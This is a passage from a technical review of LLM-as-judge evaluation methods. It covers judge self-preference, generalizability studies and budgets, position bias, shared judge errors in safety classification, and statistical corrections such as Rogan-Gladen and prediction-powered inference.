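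If cost makes a single prompt necessary, a Williams square can balance the order. Every answer appears in each position, and immediately after each of the other answers, equally often. For four generators, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB do this. In Li and Ding's analysis, averaging over random orders is enough to identify the best single answer, given enough prompts and a clear enough gap. But a comparison of two groups of answers can remain biased however many prompts are used, because equal changes in quality on the logit scale do not produce equal changes in acceptance rates. Li and Ding recommend estimating quality with a model that includes the order effects.

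### Leaving out self-scores

Discarding each model's score for itself reduces self-preference, but it makes plain averages unfair because a different set of judges then scores each model. The table shows the effect on the MT-Bench matrix. The last two columns are new calculations from Zhu and colleagues' published averages.

| Generator | Average, all five judges | Average without self-score | Additive fit without self-scores |
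|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 8.75 | 8.47 | +0.60 |
| GPT | 8.72 | 8.73 | +0.48 |
| Claude | 8.61 | 8.64 | +0.47 |
| Llama | 7.86 | 7.65 | −0.26 |
| Qwen | 7.13 | 6.91 | −1.29 |

Without self-scores, GPT ranks first on the plain averages and Gemini third. Yet the three judges that still score both models, Qwen, Llama and Claude, all score Gemini higher, by 0.11 to 0.19 points. GPT ranks above Gemini only because its fourth score comes from the lenient Gemini judge, while Gemini's comes from the strict GPT judge. These judges differ in severity by about 1.52 points, which gives GPT an advantage of 0.38 points in an average of four scores.

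The additive fit corrects for this by applying the social relations formula to the remaining 20 cells. Gemini returns to first place, 0.12 points ahead of GPT.

The order of the top three is still uncertain. The 20 scores deviate from the additive fit enough that two generators need to differ by about 0.76 points for the difference to stand out from judge disagreement. GPT leads Claude by only 0.01, and leaving the answers from Llama and Qwen out of the fit reverses their order. The additive fit also assumes that all judges separate good generators from bad ones equally sharply, which is not true of this panel.

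The correction matters less in a larger panel, since each generator loses a smaller share of its judges. When Margalit and colleagues adjusted for severity in scores from their 12 models on 420 questions, no model moved by more than one place in the ranking.

With only two families, discarding self-scores brings back the original problem. The Birch judge would give Alder 5, and the Alder judge would give Birch 7. The 2-point gap would combine Birch's real 1-point lead with the Alder judge's leniency. At least three families are needed for any two generators to share a judge.

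Discarding every score a judge gives its own model family can also remove much of the data. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLMs judge 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems on Chatbot Arena. Most of the systems came from the same three companies as the judges, so excluding each judge's own company would have removed 31% to 63% of the sample. Han and Kim kept these pairs and compared the judges' preferences with human votes. GPT-6 Luna showed no preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's, so discarding its scores for OpenAI's systems would not have removed that bias.

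### Comparing the designs

In the table, each generator answers each item once, and there are J judges. None of these designs can separate quality from a bias that all the judges share.

| Design | What it can estimate | What it confounds | Judge calls per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each generator has its own judge | Only the average for each judge–generator pair | Quality, severity and same-family preference | 1 |
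| Each generator has its own judge, and all judges score a linking set | Quality and severity, if judges have no preferences among generators | Quality and same-family preference | 1, plus the linking set |
| One judge scores everything | Differences between generators according to that judge | Quality and the judge's preferences among generators | 1 |
| Random judge for each answer | Quality, severity and judge-by-generator interaction, with extra noise from uneven assignment | A judge's strictness on an item and its reaction to one answer | 1 |
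| Separate rotation for each generator | Quality, severity and judge-by-generator interaction | A judge's strictness on an item and its reaction to one answer | 1 |
| Blocked rotation | Quality and judge-by-generator interaction, and severity less precisely | On each item, difficulty and the judge's severity | 1 |
| Full crossing without self-scores | Quality, severity and preferences among other models | Self-preference is not measurable | J − 1 |
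| Full crossing | Quality, severity, item difficulty and all interactions between two of them | Reactions to single answers and random noise, unless judges repeat their scores | J |

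## How many items, judges and runs a comparison needs

Even a fully crossed study can be too small to separate two generators. The size needed depends on the variance components, and the most detailed estimates for generators come from Anand, who collected about 350,000 scores. The generators were 42 systems, each combining a model with one of three prompt configurations. Nine judges scored the answers three times from 0 to 5, using the same general rubric throughout. The items came from MT-Bench (42 items), Arena-Hard (17), AlpacaEval 2 (32) and a set of 30 that Anand selected because systems' scores on them differed widely. This last set used slightly different systems.

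### Ceilings for two sets of judges

The table gives the single-judge ceiling for each item set. It also gives the number of judges needed, with 30 items and three runs, to reach the conventional standard of 0.8 for the generalizability coefficient.

| Item set | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
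| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Selected items | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

The other three judges are a weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of a current judge accessed through another provider. A single judge can reach 0.8 on none of the four item sets when all nine judges are included, but on three of them when only the six current judges are. A statement such as "MT-Bench has a ceiling of 0.6" therefore has a definite meaning only if the judges are specified.

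The results for the six judges are also uncertain. The 95% interval for AlpacaEval 2 runs from 0.71 to 0.90, so its ceiling may be below 0.8. The judges come from only two companies, so they are a narrow sample of current models.

Judges from one family tend to resemble each other. In a separate test with five open-weight judges, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement across families as within them, after adjusting for how much of the scale each judge used. A panel from a single family could therefore look more reliable than a mixed one. Including the same model through two providers adds almost nothing to a panel, since the two copies differed by at most 5% of the disagreement between distinct models.

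Using judges from different model families does not guarantee independent judgments. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied whether judges pick the wrong answer on the same pairs. Among leading models, the errors of judges from different companies correlated at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Among smaller open-weight judges, errors were slightly less correlated within families than across them on one dataset, but more correlated on another.

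### A D-study for MT-Bench

For MT-Bench with all nine judges, Anand reports a generator variance of 0.044, a generator-by-item variance of 0.286 and a three-way variance of 0.267. The ceiling of 0.600 implies a judge-by-generator variance of about 0.029, and the published coefficient for 30 items implies a variance between runs of about 0.10. If one judge scores 30 items once, the relative error variance is:

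0.286/30 + 0.029 + 0.267/30 + 0.10/30 ≈ 0.051

The generalizability coefficient is then 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.051), or 0.46, and the minimum detectable difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.051), or 0.63 points. The 0.029 term accounts for more than half of the error and is the only term that adding items and runs cannot reduce.

Suppose the study can afford twice as many judge calls. The table compares three ways to spend them, along with the limit for a single judge:

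| Design | Relative error variance | Generalizability coefficient | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 items, 1 judge, 1 run | 0.051 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Second run | 0.049 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 60 items instead of 30 | 0.040 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Second judge | 0.030 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited items, 1 judge | 0.029 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Adding a second judge improves the comparison almost as much as adding an unlimited number of items. A second run helps very little because it only halves the last term of the sum, which was already small.

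The same arithmetic shows that the requirement of 25 judges reflects a shortage of items as much as a problem with the judges. A coefficient of 0.8 requires the error variance to fall to 0.011, a quarter of the generator variance. With 30 items, the generator-by-item term alone is 0.0095, so the other terms together must shrink to about 0.0015, which takes roughly 25 judges. With 60 items, six judges and one run are enough, for a total of 360 calls per generator, compared with 2,250 for 25 judges, 30 items and three runs.

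Anand also checked two assumptions behind these projections. The formulas predict that averaging two or three judges divides the judge-by-generator variance by the number of judges. In randomly formed groups of judges, the variance was 0.93 to 1.11 times the predicted value. For the second check, some systems answered the selected items again under identical settings, giving pairs with no true difference. The usual test gave a false positive in 2.5% of these pairs, below the intended 5%.

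### Dividing a fixed budget

If the cost of a study is its number of judge calls, an optimal division of the budget exists. Anand calculated it for three budgets:

| Calls per generator | MT-Bench | Selected items |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 items, 4 judges | 20 items, 6 judges |
| 360 | 60 items, 6 judges | 36 items, 10 judges |
| 1,080 | 108 items, 10 judges | 60 items, 18 judges |

One run was best in every case. The variance between runs is divided by the total number of calls, however they are split among items, judges and runs. Repeating calls therefore reduces that term no more than adding items or judges would, and it leaves fewer items or judges to reduce the other terms. With one run, only σ²(gi)/I and σ²(gj)/J depend on the split. Their sum is smallest when the ratio of items to judges equals σ²(gi)/σ²(gj), which is about 10 for MT-Bench and 3 for the selected items.

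Precision improves slowly even with the best division of calls. On MT-Bench, nine times as many calls reduce the minimum detectable difference from 0.39 to 0.21 points. The larger designs also need 10 or 18 different judges of similar quality, which a team may not have access to. The calculation also leaves out the cost of producing answers. Each new item needs a new answer from every generator, while a new judge can score the existing answers, so it makes sense to use more judges and fewer items when answers are expensive.

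A generator can answer the same item differently each time, and repeating the judgment of one answer doesn't average out this randomness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on tests with known answers and found that this randomness usually added more noise than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Comparing them problem by problem reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. With one answer per item, this randomness is part of the generator-by-item variance, the largest component in the MT-Bench calculation, so new answers could help much more than new judgments of old ones.

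Human scores come out of the same budget as judge scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calibrates cheap judge scores against trusted labels and derives a rule for dividing money between them. Under this rule, about 17% of the answers in the paper's example should have had trusted labels, but only 5% did.

The researcher has to check that the planned scores exist before doing any of these calculations. The caching problem described earlier made Anand's repeated runs look identical. Some reasoning models also returned empty responses because the output limit allowed only for a score, and these empty responses could remove a judge from the panel unnoticed.

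### When the object is a single response

Kishore's tutorial on prompts, models and runs seems to answer the same sizing question, but its object of measurement is the response. It uses simulated scores for 120 requests written by learners of English. Three models score every request five times with each of four wordings of the instructions. These are the projected generalizability coefficients:

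| Wordings | Models | Runs | Calls per response | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

In the tutorial, as in Anand's results, using different judges helps more than repeating runs. The tutorial also shows why agreement between runs is misleading. Krippendorff's alpha across runs of one model with one wording was between 0.91 and 0.94, but the coefficient for a single score was 0.74.

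These figures cannot be used to plan a comparison of generators. Each learner wrote only one request, so the study has no item facet from which to estimate how many items are needed. Kishore also chose the variances. Differences between responses make up 67.5% of the total variance in the simulated scores, whereas differences between systems make up only 4.5% in Anand's MT-Bench data. The tutorial does include the wording of the instructions, which Anand's main design keeps constant.

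A similar difference in purpose explains why some researchers recommend many runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability. Repeating runs is useful for deciding which of two particular answers a judge prefers, but in a comparison of generators, random reversals largely cancel out over the items. Repeats also do not resolve disagreements between judges, and Yagubyan's two judges agreed on only 76% of the pairs.

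Methods that allocate calls unevenly often treat the single answer as the object of measurement too. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) allocates calls to minimise the largest error in any answer's score. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, 2026) extends the problem to judges that differ in price and noise. Lee's method assumes that every judge's scores are unbiased, which is not true if a judge favours one generator.

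### Rubrics and scales

Changing how judges score can help more than adding judges. Anand repeated the MT-Bench test with the benchmark's own prompt template, its 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. On the 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges common to both versions, the share of variance due to systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. The ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

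Three things changed at once, so the test does not show which one helped. The minimum detectable difference, converted to a 0–5 scale, fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 points. Most of the gain came from a wider spread between systems rather than less error.

A target close to the ceiling can require many more items. With MT-Bench's own template, one judge needs 77 items to reach a coefficient of 0.75 and 209 to reach 0.78, but cannot reach 0.80 with any number of items. With 30 items, two judges reach 0.75 and three reach 0.78.

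No grading scale is consistently best. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six LLM judges and 12 graduate students scored 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the two groups' averages was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853) and lowest on the 0–10 scale (0.805). On the 25 MT-Bench items, however, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale.

Li and colleagues also show how mixing tasks can inflate reliability. On the 0–5 scale, the LLM panel's reliability was 0.944 for all items together but only 0.632 for MT-Bench alone. Items from different benchmarks differ so much that judges easily agree about which deserve high scores.

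### Pairwise comparison

In a smaller test, Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 items. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Dropping incomplete data left 11 systems and 19 items. The single-judge ceiling was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1). It was still between 0.954 and 0.974 without the oldest models, so low ceilings seem to come from pointwise scoring with a general rubric rather than from LLM judges in general.

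A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Putting every system first cancels only the average advantage when two systems are compared, and the advantage varied between systems, reaching 25 points for one. Judging each pair in both orders removes this bias but takes twice as many judgments. Pointwise scoring also has a position effect, since judges tend to choose score options at particular places in the rubric's list. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), averaging over a few random orders of the options reduces the resulting error for most models.

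Anand's conclusion that one judge is enough for pairwise comparison holds for ranking systems as different as those in the test, whose win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, but not for close comparisons. With one judge and both orders, the minimum detectable difference is 19.1 percentage points for 30 items and 10.1 for 500. Adding items cannot bring it below 9.2 points, because the judge-by-generator variance of 0.0011 remains, though it is small compared with the variance between systems.

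Anand found 53 improvements in win rate in published papers. The median was 7.0 points, and 70% were too small to detect with one judge, even using every item in the benchmarks. Anand attributes this to small effects and limited numbers of items, but by the published figures, about five-sixths of the error variance at 500 items comes from the judge's bias for or against particular systems. With two judges, the share of undetectable improvements falls to 51%. The variance estimate is imprecise, and Anand's other pairwise analyses would put the smallest improvement one judge can detect anywhere from 5 to 13 points.

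### Closely matched models

The 42 systems range from 2024 models to current ones, but most comparisons that matter are between close competitors. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share of variance due to systems fell from 4.5% to 2.8% on MT-Bench and from 16.6% to 1.9% on the selected items. Only Arena-Hard still separated the systems well, and its share fell from 19.2% to 15.7%. For adjacent systems in the full panel's top ten, one judge gives the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and three judges do hardly better.

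A low coefficient in such a comparison does not mean that the judges got worse, because the coefficient also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that made errors on 4.72% of its verdicts. Its standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on those differences in quality. The minimum detectable difference is more useful here.

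Counting different prompt configurations of the same model as separate systems also makes MT-Bench look better at separating models than it is. These configurations account for more than half (55.7%) of the variance between systems on MT-Bench. If the object of measurement is the model itself, that variance no longer counts as signal, and the ceiling for nine judges falls from 0.600 to 0.404. On AlpacaEval 2, it falls from 0.706 to 0.567. A company that compares its model and system prompt with a competitor's can use the higher figures, but claims about the models alone require the lower ones.

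AI agents show a similar difference. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed agents' successes and failures on nine benchmarks. The generalizability coefficients were between 0.935 and 0.994 for models with particular scaffolds, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models themselves. Even with unlimited tasks, the models' coefficients would rise by at most 0.097, because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. The scaffold limits reliability here as a single judge does in Anand's analysis.

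### Selecting items that separate generators

Better items can raise the ceiling, which adding more items of the same kind cannot do. Anand wrote 71 candidate items for the selected set, including questions with a false premise and tasks with several interacting constraints. Five systems answered them, and GPT-4.1, which was not one of the nine judges, scored the answers. Anand kept the 38 items on which the systems' scores differed most and used 30 of them in the main study.

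The generator variance was 0.456, about ten times MT-Bench's 0.044. The generator-by-item variance also rose, from 0.286 to 0.474, because items that separate systems strongly do not all rank them the same way. The ceiling was higher than those of MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 but lower than Arena-Hard's.

Another advantage of the selected items was that score was unrelated to answer length. Many of these items limit the length or format of the answer. On the public benchmarks, longer answers tended to get higher scores, and length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variance between systems.

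However, the selected items lost most of their advantage when Anand compared only frontier models. Items that distinguish strong models from weak ones may not distinguish strong models from each other. A team comparing leading models should therefore choose its items using models of that level.

### Detectable differences and published improvements

With one judge and each benchmark's usual number of items, the minimum detectable difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. Anand converted 60 improvements from published papers to the 0-to-5 scale and compared them with these thresholds. The median improvement was 0.28 points.

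Seventeen of the improvements were on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points, and all were below the 0.54-point threshold for the benchmark's full 80 items. The comparison is inexact because that threshold comes from the general rubric and a universe that includes weak and outdated judges. The published figures imply a threshold of about 0.47 points with MT-Bench's own template.

A paper could also make the narrower claim that one particular judge prefers the new system. The judge-by-generator variance would then no longer count as error, and the threshold would fall to about 0.25 points, which is still more than the median improvement.

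Of all 60 improvements, 60% to 73% were below the threshold, depending on which public benchmark supplied it. Anand treats this range as an upper bound. Most of the improvements came from custom tests whose thresholds nobody had measured, and the general rubric makes thresholds higher than a benchmark's own protocol would. Anand also notes that published studies usually have more than 30 items, although the range already uses the public benchmarks' full item counts.

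The usual error bars are too narrow in both Messing's safety data and Anand's data. In Anand's data, they would have to be 1.3 to 2.8 times as wide to account for disagreement between judges.

### Why the numbers do not carry over to safety benchmarks

None of these results shows how many items or judges a safety benchmark needs. Anand's judges scored general quality. Some of the selected items were plausible but unsafe requests, and Anand did not analyse them separately. A difference of 0.63 points in quality cannot be converted into a difference in failure rates. The ratio of ten items to one judge comes from MT-Bench's variance components, and those of a safety benchmark could be very different if nearly every answer passes.

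Judge-by-generator interaction occurs in safety evaluations. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated evaluators on two Llama models under the same attack. Human labels gave similar rates of harmful answers, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation model gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation, and the moderation model flagged many of Llama 3's refusals. The other six evaluators found almost no difference between the two models, so the size of this interaction depends heavily on which evaluators the universe includes.

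Measuring rare failures also takes far more items than measuring quality. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated that a generator with a harm rate of 0.5% is ten times as likely to give no harmful answers to 458 prompts as one with a rate of 1%. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, a result of no harmful answers to 520 prompts is only 1.3 times as likely with the lower rate. To detect a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5% four times out of five, a study would need about 4,700 prompts for each generator, assuming perfect verdicts and independent failures. Adding judges would not reduce that number, because they would all be reading the same few harmful answers.

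## Errors that a whole panel shares

Generalizability theory and the Rasch model both estimate judges' errors by comparing the judges with one another. An error that every judge makes does not show up in that comparison, so both methods count it as part of the generator's quality.

Suppose a judge's average score for a generator is the sum of the generator's true quality, a bias that all judges share, and the judge's own deviation. If true quality has a variance of 0.04 across generators and the judge-by-generator variance is 0.02, the single-judge ceiling is 0.04 / 0.06, or 0.67. A shared bias with a variance of 0.04, unrelated to quality, would raise the ceiling to 0.08 / 0.10, or 0.80, even though half of the variance counted as true quality is now error. A shared bias towards weaker generators could instead lower the ceiling by drawing the scores together. In a Rasch analysis, the bias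 shifts the generator's estimated quality, but the judges' fit statistics look normal because all the judges' scores reflect the same biased value.

### Reliability and agreement with experts

Anand compared reliability with accuracy on SummEval, where three experts had rated summaries from 16 systems. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. Kendall's tau between the judges' ranking and the experts' ranking rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. The two rankings disagree about the order of roughly 24 of the 120 pairs of systems when tau is 0.596, and about 17 when it is 0.710.

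The smaller rise in tau is weak evidence of shared error, because the two statistics have different scales and the experts' ranking also contains random error. By a rough calculation from Anand's figures, tau would be about 0.59 for the small design and 0.76 for the large one even if judges and experts measured the same quality. The observed values are close to these for a sample of only 16 systems.

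The results for the best systems are more worrying, because the judges identified only 23% to 32% of the experts' top three, compared with 18.8% by chance. Adding articles or judges did not help. A highly reliable panel could therefore still be poor at identifying which of the leading systems experts prefer. The test covers one dimension of an old summarization task, which Anand thinks probably makes the judges look better than they are.

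### How often judges are wrong together

With trusted labels, researchers can measure how often judges make the same mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average error rate is about as precise as that of this many independent judges:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. On 300 pairs of answers from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 0.60, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their individual accuracy averaged 71%, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

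Unanimous verdicts can also be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of their errors may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

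Using a different type of judge may not remove shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model. The study did not establish whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading, unstated conventions in the rubric or something else.

Shared mistakes distort a comparison of generators only if they affect one generator more than another. This can happen when a judge accepts a wrong answer because it would have given the same answer itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves for this reason.

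### Safety judges and human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how judges' accuracy changes with the generator, the request and the attack, meaning the method used to get a model to comply with a harmful request. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen 3 32B, using five attacks. The simplest attack just asks. Another, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. An automatic judge picked out answers that looked harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of them. Only 1,437, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

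The researchers then tested four other safety judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful. On average the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Accuracy also varied widely between requests, averaging 70% on the 41 that were easiest to judge.

A different threshold would not have solved the problem. For Llama 3.1 8B's answers, one judge, JailJudge, gave a harmful answer a higher score than a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

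On several requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong, and adding more judges would not have solved this. When three of them misjudged an answer, the fourth usually did too. Three of the four judges were right at most 30% of the time on answers that the other three got wrong.

These errors changed the ranking of the attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. Each of Best-of-N's many attempts is another chance to produce a harmless answer that the judge flags by mistake.

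The near-chance accuracy applies to answers that another judge had already flagged. Judges would probably do much better on a normal mix that includes plain refusals. People labelled only flagged answers, so the study also cannot measure how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

### Judging the wrong features

Judges often share a preference for a feature unrelated to safety. *Safer or Luckier?* tested this by adding an apology to the start of an answer and asking judges whether the original or the altered copy was safer. The correct verdict is a tie, but nine of the 11 judges favoured the copy with the apology, by 39 to 97 percentage points. Command R Plus was almost neutral, and Command R preferred the original by 49 points.

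The effect was smaller in realistic comparisons between two models' answers. Adding apologies to all of one model's answers raised its win rate by 12 to 15 points with the three GPT-4 judges and by 1 to 12 points with most of the others. A panel of those judges would rate answers as safer because they contained apologies. Agreement with human labels did not predict which judges would be less affected, since a judge that rewards apologies can still agree with people if safe answers in the labelled data usually contain them. Choosing judges that were less affected by such features reduced the effect but did not remove it. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

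A judge can also ignore irrelevant changes but miss relevant ones. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit changed only a claim's style, but they changed it only 31.9% of the time when human annotators found that an edit had changed whether the claim was justified. They detected overly broad claims more often than overly certain ones.

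A judge that gives every answer the same verdict would pass the style test. Safety evaluators could run that test by rewording a harmless answer, and could add one dangerous detail to the original answer to test whether the judge reacts to the danger.

Chen, Chen and colleagues also found that surface features alone could predict 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. High agreement with such labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge measures the right thing.

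### What a reliability coefficient leaves out

Zhu shows that a reliability coefficient can be almost identical for a flawed judge and a perfect one. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers so that the correct verdict on each point was known. KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, yet the judge accepted 10.4% of the points missing from the answers.

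Random errors at the same rate would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.470. The judge's errors were concentrated in particular questions and answers, so they looked like real differences between answers and brought the coefficient back up.

Zhu recommends reporting the coefficient for the correct verdicts next to the one for the judge's verdicts. Varying the prompt can show whether a judge's verdicts depend on the wording, but measuring how often the judge is wrong, and in which direction, requires labels known to be correct.

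### When errors are unequal

Suppose the Alder and Birch generators both fail on 5% of prompts, and every judge on the panel catches 90% of the failures. The judges wrongly flag 2% of Alder's safe answers but 6% of Birch's, perhaps because Birch explains a danger before declining to help. For 1,000 answers from each generator, the results are:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that the judges flag | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
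| Safe answers that the judges flag | 19 of 950 | 57 of 950 |
| Observed failure rate | 6.4% | 10.2% |

Alder appears 3.8 points safer than Birch, although the two generators are equally safe. Every judge's scores show the same gap, so there is no judge-by-generator interaction and the single-judge ceiling is 1. A Rasch analysis would put Alder's quality 0.51 logits above Birch's.

Equal error rates would have preserved the tie. If the judges wrongly flagged 2% of each generator's safe answers, both observed rates would be 6.4%, and if they wrongly flagged 6%, both would be 10.2%. Equal error rates also preserve the direction of a real difference, although they shrink it. With the 2% rate, a true gap of 5 points would appear as 4.4 points. An inaccurate judge can therefore compare generators fairly if it wrongly flags the same share of each generator's safe answers and catches the same share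 of each generator's failures.

### Correcting the failure rates

A human anchor set can reveal these errors because it provides a comparison from outside the panel. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let p be the observed failure rate, c the share of failures that the judge catches, and w the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. If f is the true failure rate, then:

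p = f × c + (1 − f) × w

Solving for f gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

f = (p − w) / (c − w)

For Alder, this is (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 5%. For Birch, it is (0.102 − 0.06) / (0.90 − 0.06), also 5%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to LLM judges and gives confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in c and w. The anchor set can contain a different proportion of failures from the main test, provided c and w are the same in both. Estimates of the two rates from one anchor set can therefore be used for every generator only if the rates don't differ between generators.

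In the example, that would widen the false gap from 3.8 to 4.4 points, because the formula divides the gap by c − w. With an average w of 4%, the corrected rates are 2.8% for Alder and 7.2% for Birch.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger effect in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice biology questions, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came from Gemma, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

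Fiedler recommends reporting c − w for each generator, with an interval, and the difference between the generators. A large difference is a reason not to share error rates, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction produced a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

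Prediction-powered inference is simpler. The judge scores all of a generator's answers, people label a random sample of them, and the analyst subtracts the judge's average error in the sample from the judge's overall flag rate. If the judge flags 10.2% of Birch's answers overall, and its flag rate in the sample is 5.2 points higher than people's, the estimate is 5%. The sample has to come from the generator being evaluated.

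A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that the basic version is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples and that PPI++ improves on it. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to rankings in which earlier results determine which models people compare next.

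### The cost when failures are rare

Separate corrections need separate labels for each generator, and most labels go to safe answers. In the Alder and Birch example, a random sample of 200 answers from each generator would contain only about 10 failures. Suppose people label these samples and the judge scores another 2,000 answers from each generator. The variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues' paper imply these standard errors for the difference in failure rates:

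| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen with separate error rates | 2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.2 points |
| PPI++ | 1.6 points |

The 4,000 extra verdicts help only with PPI++. The Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than using the human labels alone, because it estimates w from few labels and then divides by c − w. Detecting a true 2-point gap four times out of five would take about 1,860 human labels per generator without a judge, or about 1,000 human labels plus ten times as many judge verdicts with PPI++.

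The problem gets worse as failures become rarer. At a true failure rate of 0.5%, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe answers would flag 2.4% of all answers, and about four-fifths of those flags would be false alarms. A random sample of 200 labels would contain one failure on average.

Labelling every flagged answer and a sample of the others would find more of the failures. But even if people found no failures among 300 unflagged answers, the true failure rate among unflagged answers could be as high as 1%, twice the rate the study is trying to measure.

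The Rogan-Gladen formula can also give an impossible negative rate, which happens whenever the judge flags a smaller share of answers than its estimated false-alarm rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one false-alarm rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which the judge flagged nothing but people confirmed 23 defects, which no formula based on the judge's flags could have recovered.

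### Human raters disagree too

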